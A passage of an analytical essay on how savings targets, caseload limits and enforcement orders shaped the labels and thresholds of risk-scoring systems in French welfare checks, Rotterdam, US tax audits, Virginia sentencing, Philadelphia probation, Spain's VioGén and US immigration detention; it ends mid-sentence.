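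The fund gives other reasons for its choice. According to the training manual that Le Monde obtained, overpayments of this size were "neither too rare nor too frequent", and the label covered 98% of fraudulent payments. The fund added the six-month minimum to avoid checking mistakes that would have disappeared without an inspector. These reasons make statistical sense because proven fraud is rare. In 2024, only 7% of checks from the list ended in a finding of fraud.

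La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, believes the real reason was money. Its *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) argues that mistakes are more common than fraud and easier to prove, so a model that looks for mistakes makes checks more profitable. It quotes a former head of fraud prevention at the fund who was pleased that the agreement with the state measured the recovery of fraudulent and non-fraudulent overpayments separately, because the fund did better at recovering the non-fraudulent ones.

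This shows that managers cared about recovery figures, but not why they chose the label, since the official was talking about collecting debts after inspectors had found them. The 2019 target is also unlikely to be the label's origin, because La Quadrature du Net cites testimony from 2010 that the fund was already testing models based on overpayments rather than fraud. An earlier target might have influenced that decision, but no document connects the two.

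Still, the mismatch was convenient for the fund. Because the label covers nearly all fraudulent payments, inspectors working from the list could find fraud that counted towards the target and also recover money from the much larger number of people who had made mistakes. In 2024 the list accounted for 26% of the frauds local offices detected, even though 93% of the checks it prompted found no fraud. Mazauric himself seems to have seen some danger in targets. He told the inquiry that he would set none for his new teams against organised fraud, except to go after the hardest cases.

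### Money the fund owes

An error can also leave a family with too little. About a quarter of the money that the fund corrects through its checks goes to claimants, but the label ignores underpayments. Members of the fund's ethics committee asked about this asymmetry, according to the committee's minutes, CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). The fund replied that claimants or local offices correct 90% of underpayments within two years without a targeted check, compared with 40% of overpayments.

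That is a fair reason to prioritise overpayments if the aim is to correct as many errors as possible, but it is less convincing if the aim is to prevent hardship, because losing €600 matters more to a poor family than to the fund. The committee also suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent errors. The fund said it was still analysing what caused the overpayments.

In November 2025 a working group of the committee asked about a higher minimum, such as €1,000. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the fund couldn't say how that would change the results, because it would have had to build a complete second model, which it considered disproportionate work. It kept €600 because its preliminary statistics had not pointed to a better minimum. As benefits have risen with inflation since 2018, €600 now covers smaller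 overpayments in real terms. CNAF acknowledges that this widens the group the model may target, so the policy has become somewhat stricter.

### New inputs, much the same people

The earlier models used information that had little to do with entitlement. The one in use from 2014 to 2020 had 33 variables, including the time since a claimant last emailed the fund. The score rose when the last email was three or four months old and fell again a month later. Receiving a disability benefit also raised the score. In profiles that Lighthouse Reports constructed, a family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits had 0.66, above the approximate cut-off of 0.6. These averages were calculated as if the remaining traits varied independently of one another, so they illustrate the model's weights better than they describe real families.

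For the 2026 model, the fund first removed gender, nationality, address, contacts with the fund and the results of earlier checks. It kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law explained why that variable would affect overpayments. It considered disability benefits under this rule, but they didn't improve the predictions enough to be included. The fund published the code on 15 January 2026, after refusing to release the version in use.

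The new score combines two formulas. The first has 17 variables and covers payments from before the fund began filling in people's quarterly income returns with data from employers and other agencies, a change that reached the whole country in March 2025. The second has 11 variables and covers payments since the change. The first will drop out in March 2027.

The second formula multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if, on at least two returns, the household lowers the prefilled income by an average of more than €150 a month and a specialist unit hasn't checked the correction. The fund told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But it estimated the effect from checks covering October 2021 to March 2023, before anyone had received a prefilled return, so it had to use gaps between what people declared on a blank form and what employers reported. Somebody who takes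 the trouble to correct a prefilled figure may be right more often than somebody who entered a low figure on a blank form, and the fund concedes that the prefilled data sometimes contain errors.

In October 2025 the fund's statisticians examined which groups were over-represented among the 5% of households with the highest scores. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a legal brief from January 2026, summarises the study. The over-represented groups included single parents, especially women, households with children, unemployed people, people earning the minimum wage or less, and families with at least one partner who was a foreign national. The study covered both the 2018 model and the new one, and the fund told its ethics committee that the two produced similar results for most groups.

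Its figures for single parents show how ranking increases a difference in risk:

| Group of households | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All households (implied by the fund's other figures) | about 16% |
| Households with the label | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, before prefilled returns | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model, with prefilled returns | 40% |
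| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Single parents are more likely than average to have a long and large overpayment, at 31% compared with 18%. But inspectors start at the top of the list rather than checking everyone in proportion to risk. Nearly half the households at the top, where several risk factors coincide, are single-parent families.

CNAF changed the model's inputs but not the label it was trained to predict, and single parents' share of the top 5% of risk scores stayed at 43%. CNAF says this is because the benefit system hasn't changed fundamentally since 2018. Prefilled returns reduced the share slightly by removing some errors. A year after the reform, claimants accepted 96% of returns without asking for changes, according to CNAF. Making the form easier may help single parents more than removing variables from the formula, although CNAF hasn't yet measured the effect on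 actual checks.

The fund also expects single parents' share of checks to fall as inspectors check more households and so move further down the list. If they checked 1% of all households, or 138,000, about half would be single parents. If they checked 5%, or 690,000, the share would be 40% to 43%. But the number of single-parent families who were checked, and might have to find two years of documents, would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

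### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. The application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, asks the court to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the scoring system. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026.

The fund has to know about a claimant's children and income to calculate benefits, and much of the dispute concerns whether it may also use those facts to choose whom to check. The fund argues that this isn't direct discrimination. The plaintiffs reply that a calculation gives people what the law entitles them to, whereas a higher score exposes them to an intrusive check. This distinction is a good one, but it doesn't settle the case, because French law allows different treatment if it has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate.

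The fund responds to the charge of indirect discrimination by saying that it aims to pay everyone the right amount with a limited number of inspectors. It describes over-representation as a statistical finding, not a judgement about the groups concerned. According to the plaintiffs' brief, it also told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant evidence. The plaintiffs point out that the study covered all claimants in 2024, so sampling error can't be the problem. A better objection is that the study described claimants with the top 5% of scores, not the people inspectors checked. But inspectors favour the highest scores, where single parents are even more common, so single parents may well make up a larger share of the people checked than of the top 5%.

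The score may also amount to an automated decision, which EU data protection law restricts. The fund stresses that inspectors choose which files to check, and 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the 2018 model went unchecked for a year. The plaintiffs cite minutes from the same working group, according to which inspectors check almost all of the top 1%. Both can be true if many more than 1% of households score 0.9 or more.

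The European Network Against Racism's statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that France's rights ombudsman sided with the plaintiffs in October 2025. It also says the fund's study "recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects". That goes too far, because the fund accepts the over-representation but denies that it is discrimination. The plaintiffs want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. As of January 2026, the written phase was about to close and the plaintiffs expected a public hearing in the spring. In April 2026, the fund was still presenting the new model as part of its work against overpayments.

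### Rotterdam counted honest mistakes as fraud

Rotterdam used a more complicated model with a cruder label. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a program built with help from the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, the training data. The data covered 12,707 past investigations, each marked "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes" cases included unintended as well as deliberate breaches of the rules, so a recipient who had forgotten to report a small payment could be labeled as fraud in the training data.

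The model had 315 inputs. They included age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions, even comments on people's physical appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a recipient. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the previous ones, and the model converted the combined result into a score between 0 and 1.

The city referred people in the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. A tenth of 30,000 would be 3,000 people, but the city selected an average of about 1,000 a year, so it probably investigated only some of that tenth. Some of those investigated had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes and looked through laundry.

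Lighthouse Reports tested each trait by changing it for everyone in the data and comparing the scores. For gender, it made one copy of the data in which everyone was male and another in which everyone was female. Being a woman, being young, having children, having money problems and speaking poor Dutch all raised a person's score when everything else stayed the same. The city didn't release the results of investigations by group, so Lighthouse Reports couldn't tell whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men.

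Despite all this detail, the model was only 50% better than random selection in the city's own evaluation. If 100 random checks found 10 breaches, 100 checks chosen by the model would find 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated needlessly. Rotterdam had also trained the model only on people it had already investigated, whereas the French fund used random checks. The city's code contained a test for over-represented groups, but staff never ran it. Later internal assessments found bias that the city couldn't remove, and it suspended the model in 2021.

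With both the French and Dutch labels, officials may treat a high score as a sign of dishonesty, although many of the cases the model learned from were mistakes. This confusion became ruinous in the national childcare affair, when the Dutch tax authority demanded whole years of benefit back.

### What American tax audits look for

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the label changes. They found that the US tax authority, the IRS, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race and didn't use it to select returns.

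Because race wasn't in the records, the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. A simple method counts someone with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, then compares audit rates. This tends to understate the gap, because it mixes some people from each group into the other. The researchers therefore also fitted a straight line through the audit rates at different probabilities and read off the values at 0% and 100%. This tends to overstate the gap if, for example, non-Black people in mostly Black neighbourhoods also face more audits. The true gap lies between the two estimates under certain conditions, which the researchers tested on data with self-reported race.

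An important source of the gap was the audit rate among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax a person owes. The IRS also audited Black taxpayers more often than others within this group.

Using the results of random audits, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of selecting returns. When the aim was to find the most underreported tax in dollars, Black taxpayers didn't face higher audit rates. Their rates tended to rise in three other simulations:

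- when the model tried to minimise audits that ended without a change, which rewards finding any error, however small
- when it looked for wrongly claimed refundable credits instead of all underreported tax
- when the researchers limited the number of more complex returns that the model could select.

When a parent wrongly claims a child who lives mostly with the other parent, the IRS can challenge the claim by letter. A self-employed person who hides half a year's income may owe far more, but the audit takes longer and may find nothing. An agency that values a high hit rate and cheap audits will prefer to audit the parent.

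Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect for income in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using audits from 2010 to 2014. Using a more flexible model to predict whether a return contained underreporting shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When they predicted the amount of underreporting instead, audits shifted substantially towards high earners and brought in more revenue. They also showed that selecting audits only by revenue per dollar of audit cost could shift the burden back towards lower earners, because auditing rich people is expensive.

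The IRS had political reasons to care about tax credits. Federal law requires agencies to estimate and reduce their improper payments, and an agency fails to comply if its rate is 10% or more. For the 2014 fiscal year, the Treasury estimated that about 27% of Earned Income Tax Credit payments, or $17.7 billion, were improper. This rate includes credits paid to the wrong person but not tax that a business owner never paid, because no money left the Treasury. That gives the agency a strong reason to audit credit claims, but it doesn't prove that the law shaped its selection rules. Audits by post were also cheap, which mattered to an agency that lost many staff in the 2010s.

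In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then head of the IRS, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding of a racial gap. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits of this credit and several others, and that it was testing changes to how it selected them. Reducing these audits lowers the number of Black taxpayers audited even if the label stays the same, but only a change in selection would address the gap among those the IRS still audits.

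Training a model on a label measured in money doesn't always direct checks away from the poor. In tax, the largest errors tend to be on the returns of people with a lot of income to hide. A benefits agency can't overpay anyone by more than the benefit, so its largest errors are among the people who receive the most support. The same label can therefore direct American audits towards the rich and French checks towards large families on several benefits.

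### Two labels for the same four claims

The invented housing benefit agency has four claims and enough staff to check two. The third column gives the chance that a claim contains any overpayment, and the fourth gives the average amount overpaid if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected overpayment for each claim.

| Claim | Situation | Chance of any overpayment | Average sum if overpaid (euros) | Expected overpayment (euros) | Rank by chance | Rank by euros |
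|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waiter with changing hours | 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 1 | 4 |
| B | Parent whose son has a summer job | 0.40 | 300 | 120 | 2 | 3 |
| C | Self-employed decorator | 0.20 | 2,500 | 500 | 3 | 2 |
| D | Tenant who may have moved away | 0.10 | 8,000 | 800 | 4 | 1 |

If the label is "any overpayment", the agency checks the waiter and the parent. The expected hit rate is 50%, and the expected recovery is 210 euros. If the label is the sum overpaid, the agency checks the decorator and the tenant. The expected recovery rises to 1,300 euros, but the expected hit rate falls to 15%.

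At 100 euros per check, the first choice makes an average profit of 10 euros and wrongly flags an average of 1.0 people. The second makes 1,100 euros and wrongly flags 1.7 people. If each wrongful check does 400 euros of harm, the first choice has a net loss of 390 euros and the second a net gain of 420. If each did 2,000 euros of harm, as a wrongful debt notice might, both choices would have a net loss, and the second's would be larger.

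A minister who demanded a high hit rate would push the agency to check the waiter and the parent, while one who demanded savings would push it to check the decorator and the tenant. A model trained on a label like the French one, which counts only overpayments of at least 600 euros, would rank the decorator first, because the decorator's claim is twice as likely as the tenant's to contain a large overpayment. If the waiter's and the parent's overpayments never reach 600 euros, they would drop off the list, however often they made mistakes.

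## Can a caseload limit or an enforcement order set the threshold?

In the benefit cases, agencies had a financial incentive to lower the threshold and check more people. Courts, probation offices and police forces are more often short of prison beds or staff, and an immigration agency may be under orders to detain people. Virginia's legislature dealt with its shortage openly by writing a percentage into law.

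### Virginia's goal of 25%

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) explains that the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up beds for violent offenders. The statute (reproduced by FindLaw) required a new sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment and use it to determine whether the goal was feasible "with due regard for public safety needs". If it was not feasible, the commission had to tell the legislature, the governor and the chief justice.

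The commission studied about 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out which traits were associated with a new felony conviction within three years. It turned the results into a worksheet that a prosecutor or probation officer fills in by hand. The worksheet covers people convicted of drug offences, fraud or larceny (theft) for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a violent felony conviction.

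The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Integration of Offender Recidivism Risk Assessment into Virginia Sentencing* (2008) lists the points used in the version of the assessment that went statewide in July 2002. A drug or fraud conviction scored 3 points and larceny 11. Being male added 8 points, being under 30 added 13, and having no regular job added 9. A 24-year-old man without regular work or a criminal record therefore scored 33 for a drug offence and 41 for larceny. A conviction for an additional offence added another 5 points.

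The commission used evidence on reoffending to rank offenders, but it chose the threshold to match the legislature's percentage. It set the threshold at 35 points because a quarter of the offenders in its study scored 35 or less. The worksheet recommended these people for an "alternative punishment", such as probation. The commission then reported that 12% of the people at or below the threshold had been reconvicted, compared with 38% of those above it.

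In 2003 the legislature told the commission to look for offenders whom the worksheet didn't recommend for alternatives but who posed "no significant risk to public safety". The instruction, in the Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2004), doesn't mention the 25% goal. The worksheet had already passed that goal, recommending alternatives for 36% of the people assessed in 2003. Real defendants evidently scored lower than those in the study, possibly because courts completed the worksheet for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible.

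The commission responded by examining what would happen if it raised the threshold a few points. The first three columns of the table come from its figures, and the last is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Score | Share of offenders | Reconvicted, everyone up to this score | Reconvicted, only the people in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or less | 25.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 36 to 38 | 7.6% | 13.6% | about 18% |
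| 39 | 5.4% | 16.0% | about 31% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 18.8% | about 55% |

The commission concluded that it could raise the threshold to 38 without significant risk, because the reconviction rate for the whole recommended group would barely change. But the people it was adding had reoffended about 40% more often than those already in the group, a difference hidden by the overall rate. The added people were still far less likely to reoffend than people who scored 39, so 38 was a sensible place to stop. The rates for single scores may be based on few people, so chance could explain part of the jump at 39.

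The table also shows an error trade-off that nobody in Virginia seems to have stated. Keeping people with 36 to 38 points on the incarceration side meant accepting 4.7 false positives (people who would not be reconvicted) for each person who would be. At 39 points the ratio was 2.3. These false positives differ from those in the benefit cases because a court had already convicted everyone involved, the guidelines already called for jail or prison, and the tool could only recommend something milder.

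The legislature approved the higher threshold, which took effect in July 2004. The commission had expected it to add 511 recommendations a year. The share of assessed offenders recommended for alternatives rose from 38% in the 2004 fiscal year to 48% in 2005.

### What judges did with the recommendation

A recommendation for an alternative to the usual sentence appeared to the judge as a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines. Judges could ignore it without giving a reason, because the commission counted either sentence as following the guidelines.

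The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report, 2004* (2004) shows how loosely the sentences matched the recommendations among the 6,141 people assessed that year:

| | Received an alternative | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for an alternative | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| Not recommended | 17.6% | 44.9% |

In all, 34% received an alternative, slightly more than half of them without the worksheet's recommendation. One in five of those had scored 36 to 38 points. For them, the higher threshold made the recommendation match what judges were already doing.

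Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation itself affected sentencing by comparing defendants who scored just low enough to get it with defendants who narrowly missed it. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, so a gap in their sentences suggests that the recommendation caused it. Defendants just inside the threshold were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

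But Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool had no net effect on nonviolent offenders' chance of incarceration or the length of their sentences. They compared how sentences changed after the tool arrived for eligible defendants and for people whose offences or records made them ineligible. Judges had become more lenient with people who scored low and harsher with people who scored high. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version published in 2024, they again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

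One reason is that the worksheet added points for youth, whereas judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency. Being under 30 could add more points than any other single answer. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. The researchers found no change in racial disparities across the state, but they found that disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. In those courts, Black defendants also got harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

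These findings cast doubt on the savings that Virginia expected. The National Center for State Courts had evaluated the six pilot circuits and estimated that diverting 555 people from prison or jail saved $8.7 million, or $1.5 million after subtracting $6.2 million for alternative sanctions and $1 million for the costs of reoffending. That estimate holds only if the diverted people would otherwise have taken up beds and nobody else filled them. Stevenson and Doleac found broadly similar results in the pilot circuits and the rest of the state, so other defendants may well have filled the beds.

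Virginia still uses the assessment, with separate worksheets since 2013 for drug offences and for larceny and fraud. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission reports that in the 2025 fiscal year the worksheets recommended 49% of 4,225 assessed offenders for an alternative, and that judges gave one to about half of those. So 24% of everyone assessed received an alternative, almost exactly the share the legislature asked for in 1994. But the statute counts time in a local jail as an alternative sanction, and a third of those who received an alternative got a jail term of under a year instead of prison. The 24% also covers only the minority of nonviolent offenders who were eligible for assessment, and judges might have given many of them the same sentence without a worksheet.

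### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department had a different shortage, that of officers' time. It supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer handled 150 to 200 of them. Most people saw their officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever they had done. In 2006, people it supervised made up more than 22% of the city's murder arrestees. The department had asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast who was likely to kill, so that officers could spend more of their time on those people.

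*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the first attempt. The researchers had records of more than 66,000 cases, and in the half they used to build the model, only 1.1% led to a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years. Since a model could be 99% accurate by predicting no murders, they had to specify how much worse it was to miss a future killer than to suspect someone wrongly. When they pressed the department's officials for a number, the officials agreed on roughly ten to one.

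The officials saw little harm in a false positive. They thought the main cost was that of more intensive services, which might be a good idea anyway. This puts *h*, the harm to a wrongly flagged person, close to zero. A value that low is more reasonable for extra supervision than for a debt notice, but closer supervision gives an officer more chances to notice a missed appointment, and Berk and colleagues mention that such breaches can lead to prison.

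The ratio caused trouble when the department moved from research to a model for daily use. Barnes and Hyatt built three versions of this model between 2009 and 2011 and describe them in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (2012). Each was a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees that are built from random samples of past cases and vote on each new case. The models classified a person as high risk if they predicted a charge of murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. Moderate risk meant predicted charges for less serious offences only, and low risk meant no predicted charges.

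The department's leaders again asked for a ten-to-one ratio, and the resulting test model put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise, probably because that ratio sets a low threshold. Under the threshold formula, if missing a serious offender is ten times as bad as supervising someone too closely, the department should flag anyone whose risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Few people have a 9% chance of being charged with murder, but 9.7% of the cases in the later data led to a charge for one of the offences on the longer list, so even the average risk was above the threshold.

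The leaders then spent weeks going through caseloads and decided they had the staff to handle about 15% of cases as high risk, 25% to 30% as moderate and the rest as low. The researchers tried different ratios until the forecasts matched those shares. In the data used to build the final version, the model made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives for the high-risk group, or about 2.6 false positives for each false negative.

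The 15% limit, which reflected how many officers Philadelphia employed, also partly determined how the department defined a high-risk person. The department wanted more false positives than false negatives, so the model had to flag more people than would actually commit a serious offence. The share who would commit one therefore had to be well below 15%, perhaps as small as 10%. Predicting over five years instead of two would have made that share too large. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious offences would also have increased it, forcing the department to shorten the forecast or accept a lower ratio of false positives to false negatives.

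Barnes and Hyatt are misleading when they write that the department considered a false negative slightly more than two and a half times as serious as a false positive. The leaders had originally said ten times, and they changed the ratio because they didn't have the staff for it. Nothing in the account suggests that they came to care less about missed offenders.

The ratio also isn't quite the error trade-off defined earlier, which is how many more false positives the department would have to accept to avoid one more false negative. The ratio instead compares all false positives with all false negatives. Comparing the three versions gives a rough estimate of the trade-off, because Barnes and Hyatt tested each one on the same 15,088 cases from 2001, which they hadn't used to build any of the versions.

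| | First version (2009) | Second version (2010) | Third version (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases forecast as high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Hit rate in the high-risk group | 22.3% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Serious reoffenders missed | 70.1% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| False positives per false negative | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The third version identifies about 70 more serious reoffenders than the first and wrongly flags about 370 more people. The department therefore accepted about 5.5 extra false positives for each additional serious reoffender it identified. This ratio is approximate because the versions also used different information about people, but it suggests that the department's actual choices lay about midway between its stated ratio of ten to one and the official 2.6 to one.

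The model also looks weaker on the older cases. In the data used to build the third version, 38% of its high-risk forecasts were correct, compared with 21% in the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that the 2001 group was slightly different. Another possible reason is that more than a third of the people in the newer data had several cases, so a tree could be tested on someone whose other cases had helped to build it. Some of the people counted as false positives were also charged later. After eight years, 45% of the people forecast as high risk had been charged with a serious offence.

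The high-risk group grew because managers found they had more capacity than they had thought. Many new high-risk forecasts were for people already under high-risk supervision, and slightly under half of the high-risk caseload was in jail or prison on any given day, so managers could let the model flag more cases without hiring anyone.

The system was a clear success for the department. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* quotes Barnes describing the department as "financially strapped" when it commissioned the tool. By 2011 the department was handling 28% more cases with 15% fewer staff. A randomised trial found that less supervision didn't make low-risk people offend more, which is good evidence that the old system had wasted officers' time on them. The trial doesn't show what happened to the people whom the model wrongly rated as safe. In 2012 the department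 was still testing how best to supervise high-risk people, so it didn't know how many serious crimes closer supervision would prevent.

The leaders chose the ratio knowingly, and the researchers published it along with the reasons for changing it, but neither legislators nor the public had a say. The choice was also more binding than Virginia's, because the department told its officers to follow the forecasts even when they strongly disagreed, while Virginia's judges could ignore the box.

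### Police protection in Spain, detention in the United States

A shortage of police can be more dangerous than a shortage of probation officers if it lowers the risk ratings of people who need protection. Spain's interior ministry has run a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system converts the answers into a risk level that determines which protective measures the woman gets. In an outside audit in 2022, the Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, claimed that the police gave only as many "extreme" ratings as they had the resources to handle.

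If that is true, budget cuts in Spain produce false negatives, and some women go home with too little protection. The claim is hard to verify because Eticas had no access to the ministry's case data and relied on public figures and interviews. Extreme ratings could also be rare because few women face extreme danger. The ministry's researchers have published studies that base the ratings on what happened in past cases, but this only partly answers the claim, because someone still has to choose the cut-offs between levels. To settle the question, an auditor would need to know where the cut-offs were and whether they moved when police resources changed. In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which no longer has the lowest of the original five levels.

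In US immigration detention, the pressure came from an enforcement order rather than a shortage. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in 2013. The software scored people's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release. An officer made the decision. Robert Koulish and Kate Evans studied successive versions and found that ICE changed the rules several times in ways that favoured detention.

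In January 2017 President Trump ordered an end to what he called "catch and release". Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had since removed release from the recommendations the software could make. This went further than moving a threshold, because the software could no longer recommend release however low a person's risk score was.

Civil liberties lawyers sued ICE's New York office in early 2020. According to their figures, the office released about 47% of the people it considered low risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only 3% from then to September 2019. Its officers could override the software throughout, so removing one option from the software can't fully explain the fall. The officers were working under the same order as the people who changed the software. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to stop denying release across the board and to assess people individually.

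The federal government has since relied more on broad categories. In July 2025 ICE told its staff that people who had entered the country without inspection were not entitled to bond hearings, however long ago they had arrived, which left no decision for a risk score to inform.

### Is a quota legitimate if legislators pass it openly?

Prison beds and probation officers will always be limited, so somebody has to decide how many people get them, and it is reasonable to think that should be an elected legislature. Voters can see a percentage in a statute and object to it, which they can't do with a cut-off that a statistician chose in private. A quota for diversion can also counteract a bias toward jail in the courts. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have.

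Virginia's quota is fairly defensible by these standards. The legislature set the goal in public, let the commission reject it on safety grounds, and approved the later increase after seeing reconviction rates. A judge still decided every case. But a percentage is a crude way to express a judgement about risk. If half of the eligible offenders posed little risk, a quota of a quarter would leave many of them in prison for no good reason. If only a tenth did, meeting the quota would mean recommending the release of dangerous people. The legislature's 2003 instruction was better in this respect because it was to identify offenders who posed little risk, rather than to divert a fixed percentage.

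Setting the percentage openly in law also didn't settle which traits the tool should count. In 2001 the American Civil Liberties Union urged legislators to block it, arguing that it punished people for who they were, including their age and employment history, instead of for what they had done. The legislature went ahead. The worksheets dropped employment and marital status when they were revised in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending changed as a result, which suggests that counting unemployment against defendants for the previous decade had brought little benefit.

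Philadelphia's limit can be defended even though no one voted on it, because managers can't assign officers they don't have. But the people who set the department's budget in effect decided how many likely offenders it would watch closely, and they may never have thought of it that way. Managers could have used the test on the 2001 cases to tell them that the most cautious version still missed 65% of serious reoffenders, and roughly how many more people the department would have to supervise closely to find each additional one.

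The American detention order shows that an open mandate from an elected leader isn't enough. The president announced his policy publicly, although the change to the software became known only through reporting. The harder problem is that people in immigration detention are held under civil law, not as punishment for a crime, and the New York case depended on whether each of them was entitled to an individual decision. Virginia's quota left room for individual decisions, but a policy of releasing almost nobody does not, however many people voted for it. Whether software that carries out such a policy has a misspecified objective or an objectionable one is a separate question.

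Spain's threshold can't be defended as a democratic choice unless someone states the choice. If the police can protect only a certain number of women at the highest level, the ministry could record each woman's estimated risk separately from the protection she received. Parliament could then see how many women at extreme risk had gone without that level of protection, and decide whether to pay for more officers.

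## How strong is the evidence that the targets caused the harm?

To blame a target for harm, we have to show that it changed how an agency chose or treated people, and that the change made them worse off. The second is usually easier to show. When HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of its Child Benefit enquiries, 5,327 families lost payments that an earlier check would have protected. It is much harder to tell whether HMRC would have moved the check if it hadn't already promised the savings.

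Four kinds of evidence can help:

- Document: an official paper or sworn statement connects the target with the change.
- Timing: the agency made the change soon after it got the target.
- Size: a larger target led to a larger change.
- Comparison: without the target, a similar agency, or the same one, did things differently.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a target caused a change, because a scandal can produce both, as the Bulgarian fraud case may have done in the Netherlands. A document that gives the target as the reason for the change is stronger evidence, although officials may cite a target to win support for something they wanted anyway. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a government gave savings targets to a random half of its local offices and let all the offices use the same model, but none of the governments in these cases tried this.

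The table lists the evidence linking each target to a change in the model or the work around it. A dash means there is no good public evidence of a link, and "fixed rule" means the system had no label to change.

| Case and target | Label | Threshold | Checks before action | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Robodebt: budgeted savings | fixed rule | document, timing, size | document, timing | document, timing |
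| Netherlands, childcare allowance: €25 million a year | – | timing | timing | document, timing |
| UK, Universal Credit reviews: forecast and yearly savings | – | timing | – | document, timing, size |
| UK, Child Benefit: forecast savings | fixed rule | – | timing | document, timing |
| France, family benefits: €310 million of detected fraud | – | – | – | – |
| Rotterdam, welfare: no known target | – | – | – | – |
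| Michigan, unemployment benefits: no known target | fixed rule | – | – | – |
| New York, unemployment benefits: no known target | – | – | – | – |
| US tax credits: improper payments below 10% | – | – | – | – |
| Virginia, sentencing: divert 25% | – | document, timing, size | – | – |
| Philadelphia, probation: about 15% high risk | document | document, timing, comparison | – | – |
| Spain, police protection: alleged limit on "extreme" ratings | – | – | – | – |
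| US immigration detention: order to end releases | – | timing | timing | – |

Documents link a target to staffing in four cases, to the threshold in three, and to the label only in Philadelphia. Targets may have influenced other labels too, but a political reason would be hard to find in the files because statisticians tend to give statistical reasons for their choices, as those at the French fund did.

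The Philadelphia case comes closest to an experiment because the department first tried its preferred ten-to-one ratio and changed it only when the model flagged more people than officers could supervise.

Among the benefit cases, the evidence is strongest for Australia, partly because a Royal Commission can force officials to testify and hand over documents. No comparable inquiry has published documents on how the French fund chose its label, so the dashes for France may only mean that nobody has investigated thoroughly enough.

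The evidence that the savings target determined the size of the Universal Credit review team is ambiguous. Expected savings rose along with the number of reviewers, but a bigger team also let the department promise more savings, so the team's size may have led to the target as much as the reverse.

In the Netherlands, the business case can't have caused the harshest part of the policy, the all-or-nothing rule, because the tax authority chose that rule in 2009, years before it had to earn back €25 million. In its 2024 report, the Tweede Kamer inquiry committee concluded that money played an important role, but this was only one of its six main conclusions. In the other five, it blamed badly designed laws, the treatment of small mistakes as fraud, weak legal protection, the misuse of personal data, and members of parliament who had pushed for a hard line.

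### A comparison of six American systems

Dedyaev compared six American welfare systems to find out why some of them turned from helping people to policing them. Two are the unemployment fraud systems in New York and Michigan. The others are:

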